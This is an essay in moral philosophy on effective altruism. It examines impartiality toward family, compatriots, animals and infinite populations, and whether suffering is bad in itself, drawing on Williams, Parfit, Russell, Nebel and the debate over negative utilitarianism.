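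Suppose that Ruth's son and a stranger's son need the same operation, which would help them equally, and she can pay for only one. Ruth can consistently give the boys equal weight in judging outcomes without doing so in her decisions or feelings. She may judge that her son's recovery would make the world no better than the other boy's would, and still pay for her son's operation. She will also be terrified for her son and merely sorry for the other boy.

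MacAskill's definition of effective altruism refers to the good "impartially counted", so effective altruism must give everyone equal weight when judging outcomes. When deciding what to do, it requires equal weight only in using the resources a person has set aside for the project, so Ruth may spend the rest of her money on her son. *Problems for Impartiality* (Russell, 2022) examines a similarly limited principle, that a given improvement is just as good overall whether it goes to one person or to any other equally well-off person, wherever or whenever they live. Russell presents this as a claim about what is good, not about what anyone should do.

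The project does not require anyone to be emotionally indifferent. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral judgements are those of an ideal observer who has no particular interests and cannot experience emotions. Richard Brandt found it implausible that anyone should trust such an observer's moral judgements. An effective altruist can agree with Brandt, since a person can grieve for a dying child and then use arithmetic to choose a charity.

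### The case for equal weight

Singer's argument that distance does not matter in itself extends to nationality. Two girls on either side of a border catch malaria. Neither chose her country, and the fever is equally bad for both, so it is hard to see why a donor in a third country should value one recovery more. The argument is weaker when the donor shares a nationality with one of the girls, because fellow citizens may owe each other something through the institutions they share. That would give the donor a reason to help her first, but it would not make her recovery better for the world than the other girl's.

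Derek Parfit made a similar case about time. He asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Economists often discount future benefits. Russell shows that if we discount welfare itself at 1 per cent a year, a harm to 99 people today counts the same as that harm to 100 people next year, and as worse than the same harm to 40 billion people in 2,000 years. There are good reasons to discount money, which will buy less welfare if our descendants are richer, and to allow for uncertainty, but neither is a reason to treat a later person's pain as less bad.

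The veil of ignorance is a more systematic argument. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. For example, $40,000 could train a guide dog for one American or pay for eye surgery for two thousand people. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 2,001 would choose the surgery out of self-interest alone, because they would have no reason to favour the American.

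The veil supports less than this example suggests. Harsanyi thought that people behind it would maximise average welfare, whereas Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst off, so the veil does not settle how to add up benefits. Rawls also used it to choose the basic institutions of a single society. It supports counting foreigners only if they are behind the veil too, and a critic who gives compatriots more weight will not put them there. People behind the veil might well choose rules that let parents favour their own children, since most of them would want to have had devoted parents. The political philosopher Brian Barry called impartiality in choosing rules "second-order impartiality", to distinguish it from impartiality in everyday decisions under those rules.

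Singer extended equal weight beyond humans in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. His principle of equal consideration of interests gives the same weight to similar interests regardless of species. It does not require equal treatment, because animals have different interests. A pig has an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting. If a pig's lower intelligence made its pain matter less, then the pain of a human infant with no greater abilities would also matter less, which few people accept. How much welfare a pig or a hen has compared with a human is a separate problem. Bernard Williams answered in his essay "The Human Prejudice" that humans may favour humans because they are human, without claiming that humans have greater cosmic importance. Such loyalty might justify pulling a person out of a fire before a pig, but it is a poor reason to give the pig's pain little or no weight when nobody's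 life is at stake, as in most decisions about how to house farm animals.

### Family, compatriots and one's own life

In 1793 William Godwin drew a notorious conclusion from impartiality. He imagined a fire from which only one person could be rescued, either a chambermaid or Archbishop Fénelon, who was about to write a book that would improve thousands of lives. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. He asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". He would have saved the chambermaid if she had been the one about to write the book, since he did not think the archbishop mattered more in himself. He later softened his view, and in 1801 he recommended family attachments because they give people many chances to make others happy.

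Most people think they have reason to favour their own family and friends, whether or not such attachments produce the most happiness. Lange (2022) surveys the debate over why. Philosophers trace the reasons for partiality to a person's projects, their relationships or the individuals they love. On the relationships view, the fact that a girl is your daughter is itself a reason to help her. A father who looks after his daughter because society runs best when parents do so does the right thing, but he misses the reason most parents would give. An impartial judgement about outcomes cannot supply that reason, though it does not rule it out.

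The case for favouring compatriots is weaker. Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that duties to compatriots are general duties to everyone, which states divide up for efficiency, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If a patient's doctor fails to appear, the other doctors must step in, so on this account people whose own governments cannot help them have a claim to help from foreigners. Samuel Scheffler described another difficulty, which is that when the members of a rich group owe each other extra help, they add to their advantage over poorer outsiders, who never agreed to the arrangement. Friends and families can also add to their advantage in this way, but few people would say that a mother's duty to her child is only a convenient division of labour.

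Williams's best-known objection concerns how impartiality affects the person who adopts it. In a 1973 essay he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener researcher will take the post and do more harm. A utilitarian will tell George to accept, and will count his distress as just one of the harms to be weighed. Williams thought it absurd to ask George to drop a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's choices change the totals. He argued that this alienates George from his own actions and so attacks his integrity. In a later essay, Williams considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. He wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he is moved by the thought that she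 is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife.

Peter Railton replied in 1984 that a sophisticated consequentialist would seldom think about consequences and would act from love and friendship as other people do, because people who live like that usually do more good than those who calculate. This accounts for the husband's motives, but two problems remain. Susan Wolf pointed out that the happiness a full private life creates is tiny compared with what the same person could achieve by working full time for the sick and starving. And on Railton's view, each act of love that does less than the most good is still wrong, even if it is good to be the kind of person who does it.

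Effective altruists do not need Railton's reply if they treat the project as one part of life. Ruth can give away a tenth of her income on impartial grounds and save her husband without a second thought. Williams's argument does count against Singer's "fully ethical life", in which every spare hour and dollar answers to the impartial standpoint. It also counts against some career advice. George's case is uncomfortably close to the argument that you may as well take a lucrative job in a harmful industry, because whoever took it instead would give less away. (Alice Crary goes further than Williams and denies that a detached standpoint can show what matters morally in the first place.)

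The objection is more complicated for people who do build their lives around doing the most good. Williams thought that people need projects that give them a reason to go on living, and for them this is one. But cause neutrality may require someone who has spent ten years fighting malaria, and has come to love the work, to switch to pandemic prevention. Switching would be consistent with her commitment to doing the most good, but it would alienate her from the only form in which she has pursued it.

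### What impartial altruists are like

Whether impartial people are colder or more detached than others is partly an empirical question. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) compared 119 self-identified effective altruists with 65 "extraordinary altruists" and 176 members of the general public of similar age, gender and nationality. The extraordinary altruists had each given an organ to a stranger. The researchers recruited the effective altruists through the movement's online channels and Singer's Twitter account, and the donors through an existing research network that had verified the donations.

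The participants answered questionnaires about loyalty, fairness and other values, and about how much moral concern they felt for targets ranging from relatives to outsiders, villains, animals and plants. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separately measured impartial beneficence, the belief that one should help whoever would benefit most, and instrumental harm, the belief that it can be right to harm a few people to benefit many. Participants also chose sixteen times between a high-impact cause and a lower-impact one, and the researchers carried out one of each person's choices by donating $1.

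Both groups of altruists scored higher than the public on impartial beneficence and overall moral concern, and the effective altruists scored highest on impartial beneficence. The organ donors expressed as much concern for friends and family as the public did, while the effective altruists expressed less than either group. The effective altruists also endorsed instrumental harm much more strongly, by 0.96 standard deviations compared with the public and 1.18 compared with the donors. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino), an earlier study of 61 kidney donors, also found that donors favoured impartial beneficence but not instrumental harm.

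The donors are good evidence that someone can make a large sacrifice for a stranger without caring less about their family or approving of harm as a means to a good end. Law (2026) observes that scholars inside and outside effective altruism increasingly treat empathy as biased and of little use for helping distant people. Yet related research that Law and colleagues cite found greater empathy among organ donors and more emphasis on deliberate reasoning among effective altruists, which suggests that either can lead people to help impartially.

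The results for effective altruists are more awkward, particularly since the movement's official definition includes side constraints and its founding texts reject instrumental harm. But endorsing harm to a few people in a survey does not show that someone would harm them, and the researchers suggest that some respondents may have been signalling that they were consequentialists. Nor do lower ratings of concern for family show that anyone neglected a relative. The sample is also weak. Of the 206 effective altruists who finished the survey, 87 failed attention checks or shared an internet address with another respondent, whereas the researchers excluded only one donor. Most of the effective altruists were men and most of the donors were women, which could account for some of the differences.

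Among effective altruists, neither impartial beneficence nor breadth of moral concern was associated with how much time or money people said they gave. Breadth of concern did predict their choices in the $1 task, but impartial beneficence did not. People who were more loyal to their family tended to support impartial and effective helping less. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people who were more loyal to their wider group tended to support it more in all three samples. These findings are all correlations, so they do not show that becoming more impartial makes a person care less about their family, or the reverse.

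### How much is left over

Chappell offers critics a compromise in which they meet their special obligations first and then pursue effective altruism with what remains. He is addressing people who think Americans should protect their compatriots from racism before protecting Nigerians from malaria, even if fighting malaria would do more for people's wellbeing. He says they can keep that priority and still accept effective altruism as the best account of how to help people in general. The compromise assumes that special obligations are limited and not too demanding.

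That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose Dana, who earns $50,000 a year and could live on $20,000, has a daughter. If she owes her daughter a safe home, good food, schooling and plenty of attention, this might cost another $15,000 a year, and the remaining $15,000 would save about three lives at the 2023 estimate. If she owes her daughter every advantage money can buy, including tutors, a college fund and a house in a better district, she would have nothing left to give, even if she earned $500,000.

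Most parents don't believe that they owe their children every possible advantage. They spend money on restaurants and holidays without the children, and don't think they are stealing from them. Parents who do this already accept that their special obligations to their children have a limit, and that money beyond that limit is available for strangers. A parent may still have a right to spend that money on herself, but she cannot say that her daughter has a claim to it.

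A parent could instead say that her child's welfare always counts for more, however much she has already done for the child. If $5,000 could save a stranger's life, or buy tutoring that does Dana's daughter a hundredth as much good, Dana must count her daughter's welfare more than a hundred times as heavily as a stranger's to justify the tutoring on this basis. At that weight, she should also save her daughter from a fire rather than a hundred strangers. Some parents would, but many who pay for tutors would hesitate to call it right.

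Chappell's own example, resisting racism in America, is harder for him because, unlike raising a child, it is not a task that anyone can complete. Racism will remain after any donor's money runs out. If donors must resist it first and without limit, they will never give anything to Nigeria. The compromise works only if each person owes no more than a fair share of the effort, which people who put justice first may not accept. Chappell himself does not fully accept that justice comes first. He is drawn to the utilitarian view that helping people more is always morally better, and he suggests that neglecting the greater plight of the global poor would be indecent, or even unjust.

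Most affluent people without heavy family responsibilities can meet their special obligations and still keep a 10 per cent pledge, and can often give much more. Someone on a low wage who supports a disabled parent may have nothing left, and the compromise rightly does not require them to give. The compromise does not support Singer's strong principle, which would require Dana to weigh her daughter's schooling against strangers' lives from the start.

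### Infinitely many people

MacAskill's formal definition of impartiality applies only to worlds with the same finite set of individuals. Without the word "finite", it would lead to a contradiction. Suppose there is one person for every integer, including the negative ones, and person *n* has a welfare of *n*. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each welfare level, so the definition would also count the two worlds as equally good.

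| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Welfare after | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Everyone is better off in the new world, so it is better by the Pareto principle, under which an improvement for everyone is an improvement overall. But both worlds contain exactly one person at each whole-number welfare level. If we pair person 0 in the new world with person 1 in the old, person 1 with person 2, and so on, the two people in each pair have the same welfare. The new pattern is a rearrangement of the old one, so impartiality ranks the worlds as equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

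This could not happen with a finite population. If three people at levels 1, 2 and 3 each gain 1, somebody reaches level 4, where nobody was before. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) shows when the integers cause trouble for a numerical measure of social welfare. The measure must stay the same when finitely many people swap places, and rise whenever nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. Such a measure exists if and only if the possible levels of welfare contain no copy of the integers, meaning no series of levels that continues forever both upward and downward. The levels 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition because they cannot descend below 1. The full range of fractions between 0 and 1 fails it, because it includes the endless series …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

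Even in the safe cases, the measure is a strange guide to doing good. It compares worlds first by how many people are at the lowest level, then by how many are at the next lowest, and so on. It therefore ranks a world where everyone is at level 2 above a world where one person is at level 1 and everyone else is at level one million.

These puzzles matter more because infinite populations may actually exist. Bostrom, in *Infinite Ethics*, argues that recent cosmological evidence suggests the universe is infinite and so contains infinitely many people. Theories that add up everyone's welfare then seem to imply that nothing we do changes the total. Russell also describes a problem in which only finitely many people suffer, whatever happens. Some hazardous material threatens two planets, and the later it decays, the more generations it will harm. If left alone, it has a 1/3 chance of harming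 the first generation on both planets, a 2/9 chance of harming the next two generations, a 4/27 chance of harming the four after that, and so on indefinitely. Burying it would spare one planet, chosen at random, but the other would suffer later and for twice as many generations.

The number of victims is therefore the same whether or not anyone buries the material, however long it takes to decay. Yet burying it lowers everyone's risk. The first generation's risk falls from 1/3 to zero, the next two generations' from 2/9 to 1/6, and the following four's from 4/27 to 1/9. So burial is better for each person but sure to turn out no better overall. Russell concludes that we must give up the principle that what is better for everyone is better, the principle that an option sure to turn out just as well is just as good, or impartiality. He is not confident that impartiality is false, but thinks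 philosophers underrate the case against it.

In *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (*Noûs*, 2026), Jacob Nebel argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. He works in the tradition of Harsanyi, who built the overall good out of what is good for each individual. Nebel concludes that, on this approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, meaning that what is best can differ from one person's standpoint to another's. This conflicts with the usual view of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with promoting people's wellbeing, which is thought to give everyone the same aim and to favour nobody.

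Equal concern seems hard to maintain when there are infinitely many people. For a finite population, Harsanyi's approach leads to a weighted total of individual welfare, and the weights can all be equal. In an infinite population, if everyone gains one unit, equal weights make the total infinite. The total stays finite only if the weights shrink, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Someone must then get the most weight. If no one deserves this from every point of view, it is natural to let each of us give the most weight to a different person.

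A defender of impartiality can respond by weakening it. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, drop the rule that a rearranged world is as good as the original. They require only that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when people swap places in the same way in both. This still favours nobody, and it allows the integer world to improve when everyone gains 1. Their preferred criterion is to subtract each person's welfare in the first world from their welfare in the second, then add up the differences. The second world is better if the total is positive regardless of the order in which they are added. Saving one child in an infinite universe is then an improvement if nobody else is affected, so Bostrom's paralysis does not follow.

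One consequence is that some worlds cannot be ranked. Suppose that in one world the even-numbered people have welfare 1 and the odd-numbered people have 0, and in another it is the other way round. Neither can be better, because swapping the evens with the odds would reverse the ranking. They cannot be equally good either, because then taking the benefit away from person 2 would make the evens' world worse than the odds' world. Both worlds would still have infinitely many people at each level, so another swap would turn each world into the other and reverse that ranking too. Goodman and Lederman accept that such worlds cannot be ranked, and prove that, given some plausible further assumptions, no criterion can rank more pairs of worlds than theirs does.

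Their method also requires the same people to exist in both worlds. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) point out in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* that climate policies change who will be born, so there is no natural way to match people across outcomes. They take this as a reason to keep the stronger form of impartiality, on which any rearrangement is equally good, even though it conflicts with the strong version of the Pareto principle.

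Nebel's conclusion may be less damaging to effective altruism than it first appears. A defender could question either the individualistic approach or the standard of rationality on which it depends. Even someone who accepts the conclusion is committed only to some people counting for more than others, which is no reason to think those people are their compatriots. Everyone alive today could count almost equally, with the weights falling off only for people in the extremely remote future. A donor choosing between the guide dog and the eye surgery would then make the same choice as before, but someone who gives full weight to people living millions of years from now would have more to reconsider.

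## Whether suffering is bad in itself or for what it does

Counting everyone equally requires something to count, and effective altruists provisionally count welfare. Suffering is the plainest case of low welfare, and nearly everyone agrees that it is bad. But people who say so may mean any of four things:

1. Suffering is bad in itself, whatever follows from it.
2. Suffering is bad for the person or animal who suffers.
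3. Suffering is bad from every standpoint, so that anyone has some reason to prevent it.
4. Suffering is bad only through its effects, such as lost capacities, ruined plans or an early death.

Nobody can consistently hold both that suffering is bad in itself and that it is bad only through its effects. But whether suffering is bad for the person who suffers is a separate question from whether it makes the world worse. Someone might agree that a retired torturer's toothache is bad for him but deny that it makes the world any worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) makes the same point about a villain's good health, which is good for the villain but may be bad from the moral point of view.

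Effective altruists need the claim about every standpoint, or something close to it, because otherwise a donor would have no reason to relieve a stranger's pain. They can hold it without believing in goodness that belongs to nobody. (Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, argues that everything good must be good for someone.)

### Two distinctions in goodness

Philosophers often contrast "intrinsic" value with "instrumental" value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this contrast mixes up two distinctions. The first is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. The second is between valuing a thing as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means to something else. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the basic idea but adds cases that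 Korsgaard's scheme leaves out, such as the wedding ring and the penicillin below.

| Thing | Where its value comes from | How people value it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What it can buy | A miser values it for its own sake |
| A beautifully enamelled frying pan | Its role in its owner's life | The owner values it for its own sake |
| A wedding ring | The marriage it stands for | The wearer values it for the sake of the marriage, and not for any use |
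| Penicillin before its discovery | The infections it could cure | Nobody valued it |

The fact that people avoid pain for its own sake doesn't show that pain is bad in itself, just as a miser's love of money for its own sake doesn't make money good in itself. Kant thought that everyone wants happiness as an end, but that it is good only in people with a good will. On Langton's reading, this is mainly because only they deserve it. So someone who thinks pain is bad only for what it does can admit that nobody wants to be in pain.

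### Agony with no further effects

One argument that suffering is bad in itself is that explanations of why things are bad have to stop somewhere. A labourer's broken leg is bad because he can't work, which is bad because his children will go hungry, which is bad because hunger hurts. If each thing is bad only because of the next, the chain must end in something bad in itself, and pain is a natural place to stop.

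A better argument uses a test the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903, which is to imagine a thing existing entirely by itself and ask whether it would still be good or bad. A woman who is alone and has an hour to live, for example, could spend it asleep or in agony. She has no plans left for the agony to ruin, and nothing she feels will hasten her death or affect anyone else. If the hour of agony would be worse, the agony itself must make it worse, because nothing else is different.

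The argument relies on the judgement that the agony would be worse, and its supporters can say little to persuade anyone who doesn't share it. The political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld, who holds that suffering is intrinsically evil for the person who has it, admits that he has no argument for this. He isn't embarrassed, because few moral claims seem to him more certain. A single case of agony that is bad without bad effects refutes the claim that suffering is bad only through its effects, but it can't show that every twinge is bad in itself, as people sometimes conclude.

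### Pains that seem good

In *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023) deny that any pain is bad in itself or any pleasure good in itself. They adopt Korsgaard's idea that a thing with intrinsic value keeps it in all circumstances, then look for circumstances in which pain isn't bad.

Grief is the most persuasive case against the view that suffering is bad in itself. Someone who felt no pain at a death did not love the person who died, so it is right to grieve. If the pain were bad in itself, the bereaved would have a reason to avoid it, which seems a poor way to think about mourning. Mountaineers provide another case. Since about 1985 they have used "Type 2 Fun" for climbs that are hateful at the time and fun only afterwards. When a route becomes easy they look for a harder one, so the discomfort is apparently part of what they want. A third case is about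 pleasure. An assassin who enjoys the challenge of a long shot makes the killing worse by enjoying it, but if pleasure were good in itself, the enjoyment should make the killing a little better.

They explain the ordinary view as an understandable mistake. Pain evolved as an alarm because of what it makes animals do. Since the alarm usually goes off when something bad is happening, people came to think the alarm itself was the bad thing.

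The cases are less damaging if something can be bad in itself and still be part of a good whole. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. On his view, the pain of grief can be bad while love, loss and pain together are better than love, loss and indifference. The climbers want a test of their ability, and an easier route would remove the test along with the discomfort. The assassin's enjoyment may be good for the assassin and still make the world worse. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield find such explanations needlessly complicated. They ask how adding something bad could ever improve anything, but a discord can improve a piece of music without sounding pleasant by itself.

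The evolutionary argument is weaker. Parental love also evolved because of its effects on survival, and few people conclude that it has no other value.

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield also accept that painless treatments are generally preferable to painful versions of the same treatments, which is hard to fit into their view. If two treatments have the same effects and one of them hurts, only the pain can explain the preference. They can reply that the painful one is merely unpleasant, since a pain's badness depends on what it does rather than how it feels. But if unpleasantness is a reason to choose the other treatment, it plays the same role in the choice as intrinsic badness would, and a donor deciding whether to pay for anaesthetic needs no further reason.

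#### Virtue and desert

In *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), the philosopher Michael Brady defends the more modest idea that people need suffering to have certain virtues. Hardship can teach patience and courage. Remorse is painful, but someone who betrayed a friend and felt none would be a worse person for it. This view is compatible with suffering being bad, and fortitude even requires it, because fortitude means bearing something bad well. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* similarly argues that pain makes bravery and redemption possible only because it is unpleasant.

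Brady's idea is a good reason not to want a life without any difficulty, but it gives us little reason to leave strangers in misery. Most of them already face enough hardship to practise patience, and a baby with malaria will learn nothing from the fever.

The idea that some people deserve to suffer is a more direct challenge to effective altruism. W. D. Ross compared two worlds with equal amounts of happiness and unhappiness, each containing one good person and one bad person. He thought the world where the good person was happy and the bad person unhappy was better than the reverse. Yet suffering can punish the bad person only if it is bad for that person. Someone who believes in deserved suffering therefore accepts that it is bad for the sufferer but holds that it is not bad from every standpoint.

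Effective altruists could accept this too. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer, 2020) allows that the reason to help someone might not hold if they deserve to suffer. This exception would seldom apply in practice, since neither the children under five who account for most malaria deaths nor caged hens have done anything to deserve their suffering.

### The Nietzschean challenge

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people who want to abolish suffering misunderstand what makes life worth living. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he credited the discipline of great suffering with everything that has raised humanity. A year later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he wrote that people resent suffering for its senselessness.

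On Andrew Huddleston's reading, Nietzsche believed that human beings have no innate worth but earn worth by contributing, even indirectly, to great achievements. On this view, people are better off sweeping Beethoven's floor or hauling stone for a cathedral than living free and comfortable in a culture that produces nothing of value, even if they disagree.

A person with these values could still reason about how to use money effectively. They might search poor countries for gifted children who would otherwise have no access to a piano, and they would value opera houses more than most effective altruists do. They would want civilisation to survive. They would spend nothing on the welfare of hens, and would value bed nets mainly because a child saved from malaria could grow up to compose.

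There are two claims here. The first is that greatness requires suffering. Even if it does, suffering is worth enduring only for what it produces, and most suffering produces nothing. Illness deepened some artists, but far more people were ill without any such benefit. The second claim is that greatness matters more than welfare. Admirers of the pyramids rarely wish that nobody had built them, but this is weak evidence. They can still see the pyramids but not the labourers' pain, and someone who had to haul the stones might judge differently.

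The challenge is much stronger against hedonism, the theory that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Many parents would rather their daughter accomplish something and be slightly less happy than live very comfortably and accomplish nothing. If they want this for her sake, they think accomplishment is part of her welfare. An effective altruist can agree with them, and can also think that a future of contented people who do nothing would be a disappointment, while still believing that a child's fever matters.

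### What exactly is bad

Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that typically follows damage to the brain's insular cortex, raises the question of what is bad about pain. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) draws on case reports that began in 1928 and on six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. When investigators used pinches, pinpricks, electric shocks and hot and cold water, the patients said they felt pain, and their hearts beat faster as other people's would, but Berthier's patients did not pull away or wince. Some patients smiled or laughed. The patients were also indifferent to danger. Most did not react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives, and a lorry nearly ran over one man even though he had recognised its horn.

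Nikola Grahek explained this by proposing that ordinary pain combines a sensation with an unpleasantness that moves people to act, and that asymbolics have only the sensation. His account does not explain why they ignore lorries. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Bain combines the two ideas, arguing that asymbolics don't care about their bodies, so they no longer experience damage as bad, and their pain is therefore not unpleasant.

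If Grahek or Bain is right, pain is bad because it is unpleasant, and the sensation alone is not bad. On Klein's account, the badness of pain may depend on whether the patient cares about it. On either view, an hour of pain that did not bother a dying patient would not seem bad in the way the woman's agony did. The claim worth defending is therefore that *suffering*, meaning experience that the subject finds unpleasant or minds, is bad in itself.

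The evidence from pain asymbolia is thin. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argue that nobody has shown that people with the condition feel pain at all. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, agree that the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous. Two patients in a 1948 study insisted that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood, and others had trouble understanding speech. But Duval and Klein note that some patients with normal speech described their experience as pain. The distinction between feeling pain and minding it also does not depend on a few patients with brain damage. Duval and Klein point out that patients on morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer troubles them. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* describes a similar separation in some advanced meditators and in people with depersonalisation, who feel detached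 from their own experience.

This distinction matters for animals, because an animal's nerves can respond to an injury without the animal minding. *Against Suffering-Minimization as Terminal Goal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that suffering is a signal that something valuable is at risk, and that it matters in proportion to the depth of the life in which it occurs, including self-reflection and a sense of one's own story. On this view, preventing human extinction should usually come before improving the welfare of shrimp. One reader replied that large amounts of probable suffering in simple animals are worth reducing even if minimising suffering isn't the only goal.

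Asymbolia counts against the author's account of why suffering matters. Patients with the condition could reflect on themselves and had decades of personal history, yet their pain did not bother them. They lacked something more basic, which a baby with colic presumably has. It is uncertain whether a shrimp has it, but that does not depend on whether the shrimp has a life story.

### What turns on the answer

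A fox has mauled a hen, which will die within the hour whatever anyone does. A vet could stop its pain with a £2 injection. If suffering is bad only for what it does, the hen's pain doesn't matter, because it will not shorten the hen's life, spoil its plans or leave it traumatised. The £2 is then wasted unless the injection makes the vet feel better. If suffering is bad in itself, the hen's pain is the whole reason to give the injection.

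The same reasoning applies to slaughter. The meat industry kills tens of billions of chickens a year, and stunning a chicken before killing it changes only the last minutes of its life. Someone who thinks pain is bad only because of its effects therefore has almost no reason to support stunning for the chickens' sake.

The view that suffering is bad in itself also has a drawback, because it counts useful pain as a harm. Suppose a clinic vaccinates 1,000 children against measles, and each injection causes 1 unit of pain. Without the vaccine, 100 of the children would have caught measles and suffered 50 units each, and two of those 100 would also have died, each losing 10,000 units of future welfare. Assume the suffering has no other effects.

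| | If suffering is bad in itself | If it is bad only through its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pain of 1,000 injections | −1,000 | 0 |
| Suffering from measles prevented | +5,000 | 0 |
| Two early deaths prevented | +20,000 | +20,000 |
| Total | +24,000 | +20,000 |

Vaccination is right whether pain is bad in itself or only for its effects. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think it is a mistake to call the injection bad for the child, and they are correct if "bad" means "bad overall". But suppose a painless skin patch gave the same protection. The patch would be 1,000 units better than the injection if pain is bad in itself, and no better if only effects matter. Most parents would pay something for the patch. On the purely instrumental view, the 5,000 units of fever and misery in the table also count for nothing in themselves, which is much harder to accept than the same claim about a sore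 arm.

#### Counting one harm twice

A person who counts both pain and its effects has to be careful not to count the same harm twice. Suppose an injection causes a child 1 unit of pain and leaves her afraid of needles, and the fear harms her by 3 units over the next few years. The total harm is 4 units. An evaluator might record the pain as intrinsically bad by 1 and instrumentally bad by 3, then add another 3 for the fear, and arrive at 7. But the pain was instrumentally bad only because it caused the fear, so the evaluator has counted the fear twice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, value that a thing has only through its effects adds nothing to the value in the world beyond those effects.

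The same encyclopedia entry gives another way to go wrong. If three independent goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, together they are worth 60. But each pair of them is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Someone who adds the pairs to the single items gets 180. A charity makes this mistake if it lists pain, lost sleep and "poor quality of life", when poor quality of life consists of the pain and the lost sleep. (Adding a happiness score to a health scale that already allows for pain can do the same.)

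### Giving suffering more weight

People who agree that suffering is bad in itself may disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for it. Suffering-focused views give suffering extra weight, or all the weight. Suppose a population has 100 units of happiness and 30 units of suffering. A traditional utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness and gets +70. A weak negative utilitarian who multiplies suffering by five gets −50. A strong negative utilitarian ignores the happiness and gets −30. Others think that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering, but that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for suffering beyond a certain severity.

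In 1945, Karl Popper argued for treating suffering and happiness differently because a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while a person who is already doing well makes no similar appeal to be happier. Extreme cases suggest another reason, since many people doubt that any number of pleasant afternoons for other people could justify a torture victim's agony. J. J. C. Smart was less convinced, and *Negative utilitarianism* (Smart, 1989) treats the priority of relieving misery as a useful rule of thumb for public policy, which a traditional utilitarian can accept, rather than as a basic moral principle.

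Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, gives the more radical reason that positive welfare does not exist. When he examines his own best moments, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call better than neutral. He knows that others describe their experiences differently and thinks the disagreement is partly about labels. However, one person's introspection is weak evidence for a claim about everyone. Someone who was perfectly comfortable before hearing a good joke also seems to gain something by laughing, even though they had no discomfort to relieve.

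Negative utilitarianism is a minority position, but not as rare as its critics sometimes suggest. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a reply to an essay by Toby Ord, cites several philosophers who have held the view or something like it. Two of them, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, counted themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family".

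#### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection is to the strong version, which holds that only suffering counts. If that is true, anyone who could painlessly kill every sentient being ought to do it, because afterwards nobody would suffer. Ingemar Hedenius published the argument in Swedish in 1955, against his own theory, and R. N. Smart, J. J. C. Smart's brother, published an English version in 1958. Arrhenius and Bykvist also endorse the objection, which is consistent with giving suffering extra weight but not all the weight.

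Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarianism has a similarly ugly implication. Suppose that everyone on Earth has 100 units of welfare between them, and that someone could kill them all and replace them with new beings who would have 101. Traditional utilitarianism requires the killing. Knutsson thinks this implication is worse, because killing to create more happiness is harder to justify than killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker.

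Another reply is that killing everyone would be unlikely to reduce suffering in practice. An attempt might fail horribly, or animals capable of suffering could evolve again with no humans left to help them. Knutsson considers these points about as useful to one kind of utilitarian as to the other. He is less satisfied with the reply that people should develop characters that would stop them from killing, since the killing would still be right under the theory if someone managed it. To avoid a duty to end all sentient life, Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) replaces the minimising of suffering with an account based on needs.

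Knutsson's comparison is a good answer to traditional utilitarians, but not to people who accept side constraints. They can say that both killings are wrong because they are killings. A negative utilitarian could also adopt side constraints, and effective altruism as MacAskill and Pummer define it would require every participant to do so.

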